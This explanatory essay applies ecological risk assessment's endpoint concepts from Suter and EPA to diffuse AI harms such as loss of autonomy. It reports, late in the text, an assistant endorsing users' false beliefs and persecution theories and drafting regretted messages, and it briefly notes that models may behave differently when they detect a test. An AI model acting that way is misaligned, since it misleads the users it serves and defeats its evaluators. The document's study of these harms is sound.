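# Choosing measurable assessment endpoints for diffuse harms from advanced AI

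## What an assessment endpoint is and why diffuse harms need one

An assessment endpoint is an explicit statement of what a risk assessor is trying to protect. It names an entity and an attribute of that entity, such as a salmon population and its abundance, or a lake and its nutrient cycling. The term comes from ecological risk assessment, in which scientists estimate how likely a stressor, such as a pesticide or a dam, is to harm living things. Scientists at regulators such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed it because legislators write goals that can't be measured as written, such as the Clean Water Act's goal of "chemical, physical, and biological integrity" for the nation's waters.

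Some feared harms from AI have the same problem. A slow loss of human autonomy, or a decline in how well a society forms its beliefs, may be real and serious, but nobody can assess either until someone specifies exactly what would get worse and in whom.

### Countable events and diffuse harms

A fish kill is one of the easiest environmental harms to assess. The dead fish turn up in a known stretch of river in a known week, someone can count them, and a spill upstream often explains them. *Endpoints for Regional Ecological Risk Assessments*, a 1990 article by Suter of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the frequency of kills of more than 100 fish as an example of an endpoint specific enough for a real assessment.

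Like a fish kill, a cyberattack is a discrete event. It has a target, a beginning and usually a trail of logs. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a particular set of largely automated attacks in 2025 that misused a model from the AI company Anthropic. It also cites a figure from Unicef, the United Nations children's agency, that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. The harm from these deepfakes is widespread but not diffuse, since each case has a victim and an act.

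A diffuse harm affects many people or institutions slightly and builds up over time, with no single event to mark it. EPA's *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998) gives an ecological example from Waquoit Bay in Massachusetts, where mats of algae clogged the estuary, most of the eelgrass died and the scallops disappeared. The assessors hypothesized that nutrients from septic systems, lawn fertilizer and air pollution had fed the algae, which then shaded out the eelgrass. No single household caused the loss of the scallops. Such damage also tends to show late. When nutrients build up in a body of water, many years can pass before anyone sees the effects.

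The AI counterpart would be millions of people who each, over several years, hand an assistant a growing share of their reading, drafting and deciding. None of them would lose their autonomy on any particular day.

Before anyone starts measuring a diffuse harm, someone has to decide which change in which entity would amount to the harm. After a fish kill, by contrast, it is already fairly clear what to count.

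### From a value to a risk estimate

Ecological assessors reach that decision through a chain of steps, and EPA's usual example is salmon. The chain begins with a protected value, which is something people care about, stated in broad terms. Salmon support a large commercial fishery in the Pacific Northwest, and they are a key food and have ceremonial importance for Native Americans.

Risk managers (the officials who will make the decision) next agree on a management goal with the assessors and, where appropriate, other interested parties. Goals are still broad, such as "restore the wetlands" and "sustain the trout population", two examples in EPA's *Generic Ecological Assessment Endpoints (GEAEs) for Ecological Risk Assessment* (2003). For coho salmon, EPA proposed in 1998 the goal of a viable, self-sustaining population that supports both subsistence and sport fishing.

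The assessors then turn the goal into assessment endpoints. In the 1998 version, the entity is the coho salmon, and the attributes are breeding success, the survival of fry (newly hatched young) and the rate at which adults return to the river. In 2003 the agency kept the same fish but named fecundity (how many eggs the fish produce) and recruitment (how many young survive to join the population) as the attributes. Both lists make the same concern definite and let a reader see what the assessor chose, though neither is the only correct one.

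An endpoint is also worded more neutrally than a goal. It names a quantity that may go up or down, whereas a goal expresses what people want. EPA asks assessors to keep words such as "protect" and "restore" out of endpoints, along with words that give a direction, such as "loss". In practice, the rule is applied loosely. EPA's own 2003 document treats a fish kill as an assessment endpoint, even though the term implies a loss of fish.

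The fourth step is to find measurement endpoints, the responses that someone observes or tests to estimate what will happen to the assessment endpoint. For the salmon, these include how eggs and fry respond to low oxygen, how adults behave when they meet an obstacle, and how many eggs survive as sediment builds up on the river bed.

The most familiar measurement endpoint in the field is the median lethal concentration, or LC50. Laboratory staff expose groups of animals to different concentrations of a chemical and record how many in each group die. They then fit a line to the mortality rates to estimate the concentration that would kill half the animals. People value the LC50 only for what it helps them estimate, which in EPA's example is the risk of a fish kill after a spill of the chemical. The closer the concentration in the river comes to the LC50, the more dead fish an assessor should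 expect. This inference is fairly direct because the test and the assessment endpoint both concern the deaths of individual fish. An assessor can also use the LC50 to estimate effects on the abundance of a species or the number of species in a river, but with much greater uncertainty.

The chain ends with the risk estimate, which Suter describes in two forms. If the endpoint either happens or doesn't, such as the extinction of a species, the estimate is a probability. If the endpoint is a matter of degree, the estimate relates probability to the size of the effect, for example the probability that more than a given number of lakes will lose all their fish. The risk manager then weighs the estimate with costs, law and politics.

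The federal water quality criteria, which are benchmark levels for pollutants, show how extensive the steps before a risk estimate can be. EPA describes these steps roughly as follows.

| Step | Water quality criteria |
|---|---|
| Goal in the statute | Protect the chemical, physical and biological integrity of the nation's waters |
| Decision by the program's managers | Protect 99% of individuals in 95% of species from the effects of a chemical |
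| Assessment endpoints | Survival of fish, invertebrates and algae under short exposure; survival, growth and reproduction under long exposure |
| Measurement endpoints | LC50s for at least eight species; for at least three species, the highest long-term dose with no observed harm |

A criterion of this kind leaves out how much of the chemical is actually in the water, so it is not a full risk assessment. It also assumes, as the agency openly states, that the tested species adequately represent those in a natural community. A reader could not guess the top row from the bottom row alone. The middle rows show how the two are connected, so readers can challenge that connection.

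### Where the distinction came from

Until about 1989, environmental scientists used "endpoint" for both the value at stake and the result of a test. That year, Suter named the first an assessment endpoint and the second a measurement endpoint, and an EPA subcommittee on ecotoxicity took up the distinction. According to the 1990 article, most ecological assessments had no clearly defined endpoints, partly because assessors used the endpoints of toxicity tests instead, so they could report a precise LC50 without stating what it was for.

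Monitoring programmes suffered from the same confusion. Many had clear measurements, but their only implicit purpose was to find out whether the things they measured were changing. The answer will eventually be yes, because anyone who monitors some aspect of the environment for long enough will see it change, and anyone who samples two sites intensively enough will find that they differ. A clear assessment endpoint helps scientists decide what is worth measuring and how intensively to measure it.

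Once the assessment endpoint and the measurement endpoint have separate names, an assessor has to say how they relate in each case. Sometimes they are the same. A forester concerned that sugar maples are dying and yielding less sugar can monitor deaths and sugar yield directly. Often the measurement is a surrogate. Suter suggests that an assessor might use the LC50 of aniline for fathead minnows to judge how a discharge of aniline dyes will affect largemouth bass. An assessor may also measure an earlier step in the causal path, such as habitat loss, and infer the effect on wildlife.

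An assessment can even be done without a measurement endpoint, though it supports much weaker conclusions. In a 1984 study that Suter describes, Krummel and others wanted to know which plant communities in western Kentucky were sensitive to sulphur dioxide. They had no chance to measure the gas's effects there and did not trust the existing data on plants. So they hypothesised two thresholds for damage, assumed that all the communities were equally sensitive, and compared a map of the gas with a map of the plants. The result could suggest areas worth studying but could not predict effects.

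EPA built the terms "assessment endpoint" and "measurement endpoint" into its general method in 1992. Some reviewers of its *Framework for Ecological Risk Assessment* preferred "indicator" to "measurement endpoint". EPA kept "measurement endpoint" because its staff already used "indicator" for several different things, including the number of permits issued and the level of a chemical in sediment, and some of these had no bearing on any assessment endpoint. By 1998, people were applying "measurement endpoint" to measures that had nothing to do with effects, so EPA replaced it with "measure of effect" and added separate names for measures of exposure and measures of the ecosystem itself. EPA's 2003 document treats "measure of effect" and "measurement endpoint" as synonyms.

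### The highest value that can be assessed

An assessment endpoint must be something that society values, but choosing one is not a claim about what matters most. Suter describes endpoints as "the highest values that can be assessed formally", which he distinguishes from ultimate values. In a regional assessment, the ultimate value is the quality of life of the people who live there. That depends on food, clean air and water, beauty, recreation, and the absence of floods and destructive fires, in some combination that Suter calls indefinable and that no formal assessment can cover. Officials consider ultimate values during risk management, when they weigh the assessor's results together with political, economic and ethical questions.

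Suter objects just as firmly to phrases such as "ecosystem integrity". They "adequately express the longing of legislators for a good natural environment", and a risk manager may consider them, but an assessor cannot measure them or model them from measurements.

This limits what an endpoint can do, but it also means that an assessor who picks the abundance of salmon does not have to show that salmon are all that matters about a river, or that abundance is all that matters about salmon. It is the manager's job to judge, openly, how well salmon abundance represents the good of the region. The phrase "can be assessed" also makes the highest level at which an endpoint can be set depend on the state of the science. In 1990 Suter thought populations were the most useful level, largely because data on whole ecosystems were generally unavailable and nobody had shown that ecosystem models were valid.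 Better data and models would allow endpoints at a higher level.

### The position for AI in 2026

Human autonomy ranks high on this scale, alongside integrity and quality of life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its chapter on autonomy describes major gaps. Researchers have no consensus definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, and have practical difficulty assessing it. Outsiders get little access to data on how people use chatbots, and few studies follow users for long enough to tell a short-term adjustment from a lasting change. Small effects on individuals could also accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold, though Bengio and colleagues call these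 possibilities "highly speculative". Researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects, so nobody can show whether the harm is under way.

These gaps fall at different points of the ecological chain. The missing definition is a gap at the assessment endpoint, and the missing data and long-term studies are gaps at the measurement endpoints. The missing methods for aggregate effects concern the inference from measurement endpoints to the assessment endpoint, which is difficult in much the same way as inferring the abundance of a species from an LC50. EPA warned in 1992 that a change at a lower level of organisation may not show up at a higher one, for reasons that include compensating mechanisms. Something similar could hold for AI if people who lose a skill work beside others who have kept it. But a loss that is tolerable in any one person could also become serious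 once a whole profession shares it.

The lack of a consensus definition is probably less of an obstacle than it sounds. Ecological assessors did not wait to agree on what "integrity" means. EPA advised them to pick key entities or processes in the particular ecosystem, and the attributes that best represent integrity there. For example, they could assess the abundance and distribution of eelgrass instead of "estuarine integrity". AI assessors could do the same, as long as they state their choice.

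The *Singapore Consensus* by Bengio and colleagues, published in July 2026 after a May meeting of researchers from 13 countries, covers a wider range of impacts and is no more encouraging. It describes the downstream consequences of AI as "diffuse and systemic", which makes it fundamentally hard to characterise impacts and risks with high confidence. It adds that current research greatly under-emphasises assessing and forecasting effects on society. It cites a study by Dai and others, who analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists broke the story. This is an impressive early signal, but as an assessment it has the same weakness as the old monitoring programmes, because a rise in such posts doesn't establish whether the thing at risk is mental health, autonomy or friendship between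 people.

To illustrate a complete chain for AI, suppose the protected value is epistemic health, meaning how well people and institutions form, check and share beliefs. A health ministry sets the goal of keeping patients well informed about their own care. For the entity, the assessor picks adults who regularly ask an AI assistant about their health, and for the attribute, the accuracy of their beliefs about their conditions. The measurement endpoint is the change in their questionnaire scores over a year of use, compared with that of similar people who do not use an assistant. The risk estimate is the probability that accuracy falls by more than a stated amount.

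A critic could fairly object that beliefs about illness are only a small part of epistemic health, or that a questionnaire will miss people who still give the right answers but have stopped checking them. Critics can make these objections because the endpoint specifies what will be measured and how, which the term "epistemic health" alone does not.

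## How ecological assessors choose and defend endpoints

The health ministry's assessor could have picked many other endpoints, such as how often patients check an answer or how soon they see a doctor. Ecologists have even more to choose from, because a single river holds many species and each has several attributes that someone might want to protect. They use published criteria to narrow the list. They also need to be able to defend their choice in court, since a manufacturer may object when an endpoint leads to a ban.

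### Suter's criteria for an assessment endpoint

Suter sets five criteria for an assessment endpoint: social relevance, biological relevance, an unambiguous operational definition, accessibility to prediction and measurement, and susceptibility to the hazard.

Social relevance means that the public and decision makers understand and value the thing at risk. It matters because an assessment of risks to nematodes or aphids is unlikely to influence a decision. The assessor can still include an obscure species that is especially susceptible, but has to show how its loss would affect something people value.

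Biological relevance depends on what happens at the next level up of organisation. Infertility in individual animals matters to the extent that it shrinks the population, and the loss of a major grazing species matters less if other grazers can take over its role. An endpoint can also have social relevance without biological relevance. Bald eagles nearly died out in the contiguous United States, apparently with no significance for other living things, yet Suter accepts their abundance as an important endpoint on social grounds alone.

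An operational definition needs a subject and a characteristic, such as bald eagles and a percentage reduction in their range. "Ecosystem integrity" fails because nobody can say at what point an ecosystem has lost it. "Balanced indigenous populations" fails because it is unclear what the populations should be in balance with. EPA noted in 2003 that the Clean Water Act refers to a balanced indigenous population of fish, shellfish and invertebrates, although a biological population contains only one species. Even "fish" could mean individual fish, a population, or all the fish species in a river.

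The beauty of a landscape is a harder case because people care about it and can say so. As small farms disappeared from the southeastern United States, woodland replaced fields and barns. Whether that counts as a loss depends on how the observer feels about farming. Suter would use beauty as an endpoint only where opinion surveys find a consensus about a specific action. He sees no way to define it in advance for a whole region.

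An endpoint is accessible to prediction only if assessors have toxicity tests with statistical models to extrapolate from them, measurements of how similar systems responded to similar hazards, or a mathematical model of the response. Suter rules out the effects of pollution on sharks as an endpoint because toxicologists don't use sharks in tests and there are no good fisheries data on them.

Susceptibility combines exposure to the hazard with a response to it. Suter ranks it as high as the other criteria but says little about it because he considers it too complex for his article. He suggests that when a hazard is new, a screening assessment should establish susceptibility before the size of the effects is estimated.

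Other writers had proposed a further criterion, the seriousness of the effect, meaning its severity, extent and reversibility. Suter leaves it out because he thinks an effect that matters to society and to the ecosystem should not be ignored just because something worse is possible. He wants assessors to estimate both grave, improbable effects and milder, probable ones so that the risk manager can weigh them against each other. This matters for diffuse harms because ranking endpoints by the worst single outcome would tend to exclude them. Assessors still have to do some ranking when money is short, and EPA advises them to keep the endpoints that are most relevant and most susceptible.

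### Should available data decide what is protected?

Suter concedes that leaving out sharks may seem "inappropriately dismissive of a large group of organisms", but argues that nobody can assess everything. He says assessors should concentrate on endpoints with good data and methods, such as the production of bony fish, unless a clear hazard of major social significance attracts money for extensive research.

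This exception is circular, because a hazard to sharks is unlikely to become clear until someone collects data on sharks, and nobody will fund that work until the hazard is clear. Applied repeatedly, the rule would keep assessors working on the species that toxicologists happened to study first.

EPA wrote in its 1998 guidelines that "data availability alone is not an adequate criterion for selection" of an endpoint. An attribute must be measurable, but an assessor may choose it even if the methods, models and data don't yet exist. When direct measurement is impossible, as with toxicity in an endangered species, the assessor looks for a surrogate.

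Little is known about the toxicology of marine mammals, for example, or about their exposure to pollutants, and laboratories don't test chemicals on whales or seals. Sharks are similar in these respects, although mass deaths of marine mammals are easier to notice because the carcasses wash up on beaches. But the Marine Mammal Protection Act protects marine mammals as individual animals, so EPA includes their survival, fecundity and growth among its endpoints. It estimates the effects from tests on rodents, which may be a poor guide to effects on marine mammals.

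Suter's argument is reasonable for planning one assessment on a fixed budget, but it is a bad way to decide what deserves protection. An assessor could avoid the worst of the problem by keeping sharks on the list and stating that nobody can yet quantify the risk. EPA's guidelines support this approach. In them, EPA advises assessors to report a conclusion in words rather than drop it because it is hard to quantify. AI assessors face the same temptation. Developers have plenty of data on how accurately their systems complete tasks but far less on whether users still form their own judgements, so an assessor guided by available data would measure accuracy and leave out the effect on users' judgement.

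### Ten criteria for a measurement endpoint

Suter has a separate list of ten criteria for measurement endpoints. They are mostly about getting a usable signal.

| Criterion | Reason or example |
|---|---|
| Corresponds to or predicts an assessment endpoint | The share of a landscape with visible disturbance may help predict how people judge its beauty |
| Readily measured | Existing techniques should give accurate results quickly and cheaply |
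| Suits the scale of the hazard | The number of young salmon leaving a river reflects the whole river system, so it is no use for judging one waste pipe |
| Suits the route of exposure | Burrowing rodents take in more contaminated soil than rodents that nest on the surface |
| Suits the timing of the hazard | Leaf damage stays visible after a brief pollution episode, while photosynthesis soon recovers |
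| Low natural variability | Large natural swings hide the effect or force the assessor to take many samples |
| Diagnostic | Stress hormones indicate stress in general; one kind of DNA damage points specifically to the pollutant benzo[a]pyrene |
| Broadly applicable | Mice of one genus live almost everywhere in the United States, armadillos in only a small part |
| Standard | Shared methods allow precise comparisons between sites |
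| Existing data series | Past records show the background level and the trend, and they are free |

The first criterion matters most, because a measurement that meets the other nine can still be useless. Suter complains that the literature is full of traits that scientists measured carefully but could not translate into anything of social or biological importance. A measurement does not have to predict an assessment endpoint by itself, because several can be combined in a statistical or mathematical model.

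Suter admits that assessment endpoints can't always meet all their criteria, and that measurement endpoints almost never do. The purpose of the assessment determines which criteria an assessor can give up. When peregrine falcons declined, the endpoint was obvious and the task was to find the cause. Assessors needed diagnostic measurements, such as the concentrations of synthetic chemicals in falcons that failed to reproduce. Low cost mattered less, because the public will pay to investigate a problem it knows is serious.

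An assessor who wants to know whether anything is going wrong across a region is in a weaker position, with no suspected cause and no agreement on what is being harmed. Suter suggests combining measurements with different strengths. Free data from existing programmes can cover a wide area, even if they fit the purpose imperfectly. The assessor can take more sensitive measurements in especially vulnerable places, such as estuaries, where persistent pollutants collect in the sediment. A crude general signal, such as the frequency of fish kills, can show that something has changed without identifying the cause. Most of the diffuse harms that people fear from AI require this kind of assessment.

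### EPA's three criteria

In 1998 EPA reduced the criteria for choosing an assessment endpoint to ecological relevance, susceptibility, and relevance to management goals. The first two make the choice scientifically defensible, and the third makes it more likely that someone will use the result. After choosing a value, the assessor defines it as an entity and a measurable attribute. With this order, the available data influence the choice less than they do with Suter's list.

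In one of the agency's examples, someone wants to spray a lake with pesticide to control insects. The pesticide kills midges, which support the food web of a native fish that anglers like to catch. An assessor could choose the midges as the endpoint, since they are both susceptible and ecologically important, but few members of the public would care about them. The fishery is a better endpoint because it covers the same ecological concern and also matters to the community. Measuring the effect on midges then helps to estimate the risk to the fish. If an important endpoint is unpopular and has no such substitute, the assessor may have to defend it to the risk manager.

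The guidelines also cover much of what Suter left out about susceptibility. Sensitivity varies with age. For example, fine sediment in a river bed can smother salmon eggs and newly hatched fry. Effects can also appear long after the exposure. The temperature at which a marine turtle's eggs develop affects the sex ratio of the hatchlings, but this affects the population only years later, when those turtles begin to breed.

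An assessment of freshwater mussels that looks only at the mussels and their habitat can miss the main risk to them. Mussel larvae must spend a month attached to the gills of a fish, and each mussel species needs a particular fish species. If that fish disappears, the mussels will die out, even if managers fully restore their habitat and whatever drove away the fish does the mussels no direct harm.

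Other mistakes on the agency's list are easier to spot. An assessor studying sediment may find little effect on catfish, which are less sensitive to it than salmon. Insect-eating birds are the wrong choice for assessing a pesticide applied to seeds, because they don't eat the seeds. For an endangered species, an assessor who chooses survival as the attribute may miss an important effect on recruitment.

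At Waquoit Bay, where algae had displaced the eelgrass, the assessors broke the general goal of restoring the bay into ten objectives, then chose eight entities and their attributes as endpoints. One endpoint was the area and patch size of the eelgrass beds. The reasons for choosing it match the three criteria almost exactly: scallops and young fish depend on eelgrass, it is highly sensitive to excess algae, and people who use the bay see it as a sign of health.

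### Generic endpoints and how EPA defended them

In 2003 EPA published a set of 15 generic endpoints so that assessors would not have to start from scratch. Each pairs a broad type of entity with an attribute, and the assessor makes it specific. For example, an assessor might define "kills of organisms" as the death of at least ten fish of any species in one episode, within a kilometre downstream of a waste pipe. The agency defended each endpoint on the grounds that it had support in law, policy or past decisions and that estimating effects on it was practical. A selection of the endpoints shows how uneven the support is.

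| Generic endpoint | Support in law or precedent | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Kills of organisms | The agency restricted the pesticides diazinon and carbofuran after bird kills | Standard lethality tests predict kills, but small birds can die unseen among crops |
| Gross anomalies in organisms | Deformed oysters helped prompt limits on tributyltin, a chemical in boat paint | Surveyors can easily see tumours and deformities |
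| Extirpation (local loss) of a population | The agency vetoed a dam permit partly because the project would wipe out local bird populations | Ease of detection depends on how conspicuous the species is |
| Area of an ecosystem | The Clean Water Act and a 1977 presidential order protect wetlands | Surveyors have established methods for mapping wetlands |
| Function of an ecosystem | Support exists mainly for wetlands | Loss of function is hard to observe unless the area also shrinks |

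Environmental statutes gave EPA limited legal support for its choice of endpoints. Nearly all tell the agency to protect "the environment", and many mention fish, wildlife or estuaries, but few say which attribute of these to protect. EPA therefore relied mainly on precedent, using its own earlier decisions as evidence of what Congress and the agency had meant by protection.

Federal courts have upheld the regulation of chemicals to prevent kills, even in the absence of effects on populations or communities. These rulings helped assessors defend kills as an endpoint where the biology alone might not have been enough, since a flock of dead birds doesn't prove that the population is in decline. The EPA had prohibited diazinon on golf courses and sod farms after widespread, repeated bird kills, and it later cited continuing kills when it agreed with manufacturers to end all outdoor residential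 use. Its reporting rules for pesticides are also an example of how a generic attribute becomes specific. An incident counts as more severe if it involves 200 birds of a flocking species, 50 songbirds, or only 5 birds of prey.

Assessors need to define the entity as carefully as the attribute. Ecologists traditionally define a population as a discrete group that interbreeds, but in the field such groups often have no clear boundaries. EPA introduced the term "assessment population" for the members of one species in an area that the assessor defines as relevant. For example, the kingfishers along 20 metres of stream would be too few, since that stretch can't support even one pair, and all the kingfishers in North America would be far too many. The kingfishers on one lake or in one watershed might be about right.

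The choice of scale can decide the result. A local stressor's effect is diluted when assessed over a large area, while over a small area it may be severe but seem too trivial to act on. EPA tells assessors to set the scale at the start and forbids them to adjust it during the analysis to get the answer they want. The same warning would apply to an AI company that reported an average over all its users when the harm fell mostly on new trainees in one profession.

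Precedent is a good defence against a legal challenge, but it favours what the agency has already protected. The 2003 document also lists candidates that did not make the main table, including courtship and migratory behaviour, genetic diversity, resilience, and nutrient cycling outside wetlands. It expresses concern about excluding valid endpoints and recommends a review about every five years. EPA's second edition, published in 2016, left the original list unchanged.

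### Why EPA added ecosystem services

The second edition added a different kind of endpoint, the ecosystem service. This is something a working ecosystem provides that contributes to human well-being, such as food, clean water, a stable climate or fine scenery. EPA had several reasons for adding it. Many people who make or influence decisions don't know that the invertebrates on a river bed feed the fish, or what the fish do for the region. Economists also need benefits they can value in money, because a presidential order requires an analysis of costs and benefits for federal rules that cost more than $100 million a year. And the Clean Air Act describes its ecological goals in terms of human welfare.

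The new endpoints have a weaker basis than the old ones. No law or regulation calls for assessing risks to ecosystem services, although a 2015 executive memorandum encouraged agencies to consider them. Assessors can estimate some services only qualitatively, and they need more research before they can assess others.

A more serious problem is that services can rise as an ecosystem comes under heavier use. A trout population that nobody fishes provides no service by this measure. It provides more if someone builds a road and a car park, and more still if anglers eat their catch instead of releasing it. A Louisiana swamp provided water treatment worth $215,000 a year while it received untreated effluent, and that value fell to zero once the effluent stopped. Herbicide running into a lake may make the water clearer for swimmers while leaving fewer fish for anglers.

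For these reasons, EPA still requires its conventional endpoints and uses ecosystem services as an optional supplement. AI assessors would run into the same paradox if they valued human judgement only for the services it provides. Once an AI assistant writes all of a person's letters, that person's ability to write provides no service, so they would not count its loss as a harm.

### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

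Decision analysts, who help people choose between options when they have several objectives, also have to turn values into measures. Ralph Keeney and Robin Gregory, in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005), sort measures by how they relate to the objective. A natural attribute is a scale in general use that directly describes what people care about, such as dollars for cost or the number of deaths for safety. A proxy attribute may also be a scale in general use, but it measures the objective only indirectly. A constructed attribute is a scale built for a particular decision, often by describing several levels in words. Keeney and Gregory prefer a natural attribute where one exists, then a constructed one, and a proxy only as a last resort.

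In these terms, the number of fish that die in a spill is a natural attribute of a fish kill, and the LC50 is a proxy for it. Ecologists rely on proxies far more than decision analysts would like. They defend this on the grounds that an assessor models the link from the proxy to the endpoint, whereas in a simpler decision the manager might have to guess it.

Keeney and Gregory also want an attribute to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. These criteria largely overlap with Suter's, but their treatment of constructed scales offers a way to measure values that he would set aside as indefinable. For example, an assessor could construct a scale for a patient's control over a medical decision. At the top level, the patient chooses a treatment and can explain why. At the middle level, the patient follows an AI assistant's recommendation after asking about the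 alternatives. At the bottom level, the patient accepts the recommendation without reading the reasons for it.

Such a scale is direct and easy to understand, but it is also easy to abuse because whoever writes the descriptions decides what good control looks like. Two raters may also place the same patient on different levels. The scale would need testing before anyone relied on it.

### How far the method carries over to AI

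Suter's five criteria can be applied to people as well as fish. The earlier example, the accuracy of patients' beliefs about their own conditions, has social relevance because patients and health officials both care about it. In place of biological relevance, an assessor could ask what happens at the next level up, for example whether false beliefs lead patients to refuse treatment or whether clinics have to spend time correcting them. The endpoint has an entity and an attribute, a questionnaire can measure it, and people who regularly consult an AI assistant are clearly exposed.

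Salmon cannot consent to a dam, so in ecology the people whose values determine the endpoint are different from the entity at risk. When the endpoint is human autonomy, the people at risk are also the ones whose values determine it, and they can consent. Someone may gladly hand over their travel bookings, or even their investments, to an AI, knowing what they are giving up. An assessor who counted this as harm would be overriding the choice that autonomy is supposed to protect.

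But consent can't settle the matter, because people may agree without foreseeing how hard it will be to take a task back, and years of reliance may change the opinions they would give in a survey. Assessors could instead choose an attribute that doesn't fall merely because people delegate, such as their ability to do the task themselves when they want to. The risk manager and the people concerned would then decide separately whether a freely chosen loss is acceptable.

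AI also changes much faster than most pollutants. Aniline is always the same molecule, so an old LC50 for it remains useful. A company may update an assistant several times a year, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. Developers can also train a model on a published test, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Two of Suter's criteria for measurements, standard methods and a long data series, can therefore become weaknesses, because developers have more chance to optimise for a test the longer it stays public and unchanged.

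The problem mainly affects measurements of the model. Endpoints that concern people should remain useful for longer. EPA describes a national programme that studied ozone damage using crop yield as its endpoint, which also let it account for sulphur dioxide and soil moisture. The accuracy of patients' beliefs could likewise be used to study an assistant, its successor or a search engine.

Susceptibility is a less useful criterion when exposure is widespread. An ecologist can rule out many species because they are never exposed to the pesticide, but nearly everyone encounters AI in some form, if only in search results or a colleague's draft. AI assessors therefore have to look for differences in sensitivity and amount of use. Like the salmon fry, a trainee who has never drafted a contract alone may be harmed more than a lawyer with twenty years' practice. Avoiding the stressor may not be enough,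 as with the mussels, since a patient who never opens an assistant still depends on a doctor who does. Widespread exposure also leaves few unexposed people for comparison.

Finally, few statutes name human autonomy or sound public belief as something to protect from AI, though there are exceptions, for example the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative techniques. Environmental statutes rarely name an attribute either, so the lack of precedents is the bigger gap. One way to start filling it may be to review existing statutes for what society values, as EPA says its staff did for the environment in 1983. They read statutes from 1785 to 1978 and concluded that legislators wanted to prevent any loss in the quality, quantity or utility of resources that the public values.

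AI assessors could read existing law in the same way. Informed consent rules protect a patient's understanding before treatment, and the law of undue influence lets courts set aside a will or contract if one person dominated another's judgement. Neither body of law was written for software, but each protects a specific person and comes close to naming an attribute.

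## Turning human autonomy into endpoints

Someone who rewrites a will under undue influence may understand every clause even though the will doesn't express their own wishes. An assessor who checked only for understanding, as informed consent rules do, would miss the influence, so autonomy needs more than one endpoint.

### Authenticity, agency and competence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes autonomy as people's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and govern their actions accordingly. It divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and did not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

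Each of the three leads to a different entity and attribute. The endpoints in this table are illustrations.

| Part of autonomy | Entity | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Adults who ask an assistant for advice about a close relationship | Agreement between their decisions and their own values |
| Agency | People who let an assistant manage their bank account | Ability to inspect and reverse what it does |
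| Competence | Doctors who examine patients with AI support | Accuracy without that support |

A person can lose one of these and keep the others. A bank customer may have sound judgement and settled values but be unable to cancel a payment the assistant has made. A doctor whose unaided accuracy has fallen may still make decisions that fully reflect their own values.

### Rating conversations for disempowerment

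The largest attempt to measure authenticity comes from inside an AI company. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from about a week in December 2025. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their values, or their actions conflict with those values.

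Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

The word "situational" narrows the claim. For privacy reasons, the researchers could analyse only single conversations, so they left out how many options a person has in life. Their definition counts a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values as empowered, but not a millionaire who has been deceived. It therefore covers authenticity and part of competence, but little of the opportunity and freedom that Bengio and colleagues include in agency. It also leaves out people's influence over institutions.

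Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion concerns false beliefs. Value judgement distortion can arise when users hand their moral judgements to the assistant, and action distortion when they hand over decisions or actions that involve their values. The researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were or what they did next. They make a comparison with a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. That control creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. In EPA's vocabulary, a rating of potential is closer to a measure of exposure than to a measure of effect.

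A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each distortion. For value judgements, "mild" describes a user who occasionally asks the assistant's opinion, and "severe" one who systematically hands over moral judgement. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. Finally, the researchers used software to group and summarise similar conversations, so nobody had to read users' messages.

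To validate the model's ratings, Sharma and colleagues compared them with human ratings of the same conversations. More than 95% were within one level of the human rating, and the screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. Agreement within one level is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that people had not rated severe. The comparison also tests only whether the model rates a transcript as a person would, and neither can observe the user's values.

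Severe potential was rare. The highest rate was for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). That would be 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so the overall average would depend heavily on how many people use Claude to write code.

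Signs of actual harm were even rarer. The model flagged actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

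The study detected no actual distortion of value judgements. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method relied on users recognising the harm within the same conversation. People whose values have shifted under an assistant's influence may feel that they have made up their own minds. Relying on users to notice the harm is therefore least reliable for authenticity, the part of autonomy that the study comes closest to measuring.

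Claude was usually not the only cause. In conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude rarely invented falsehoods and more often agreed too readily with what users already believed. Many users sought this agreement and built on it. Some developed theories of persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges, while Claude confirmed each new step in them.

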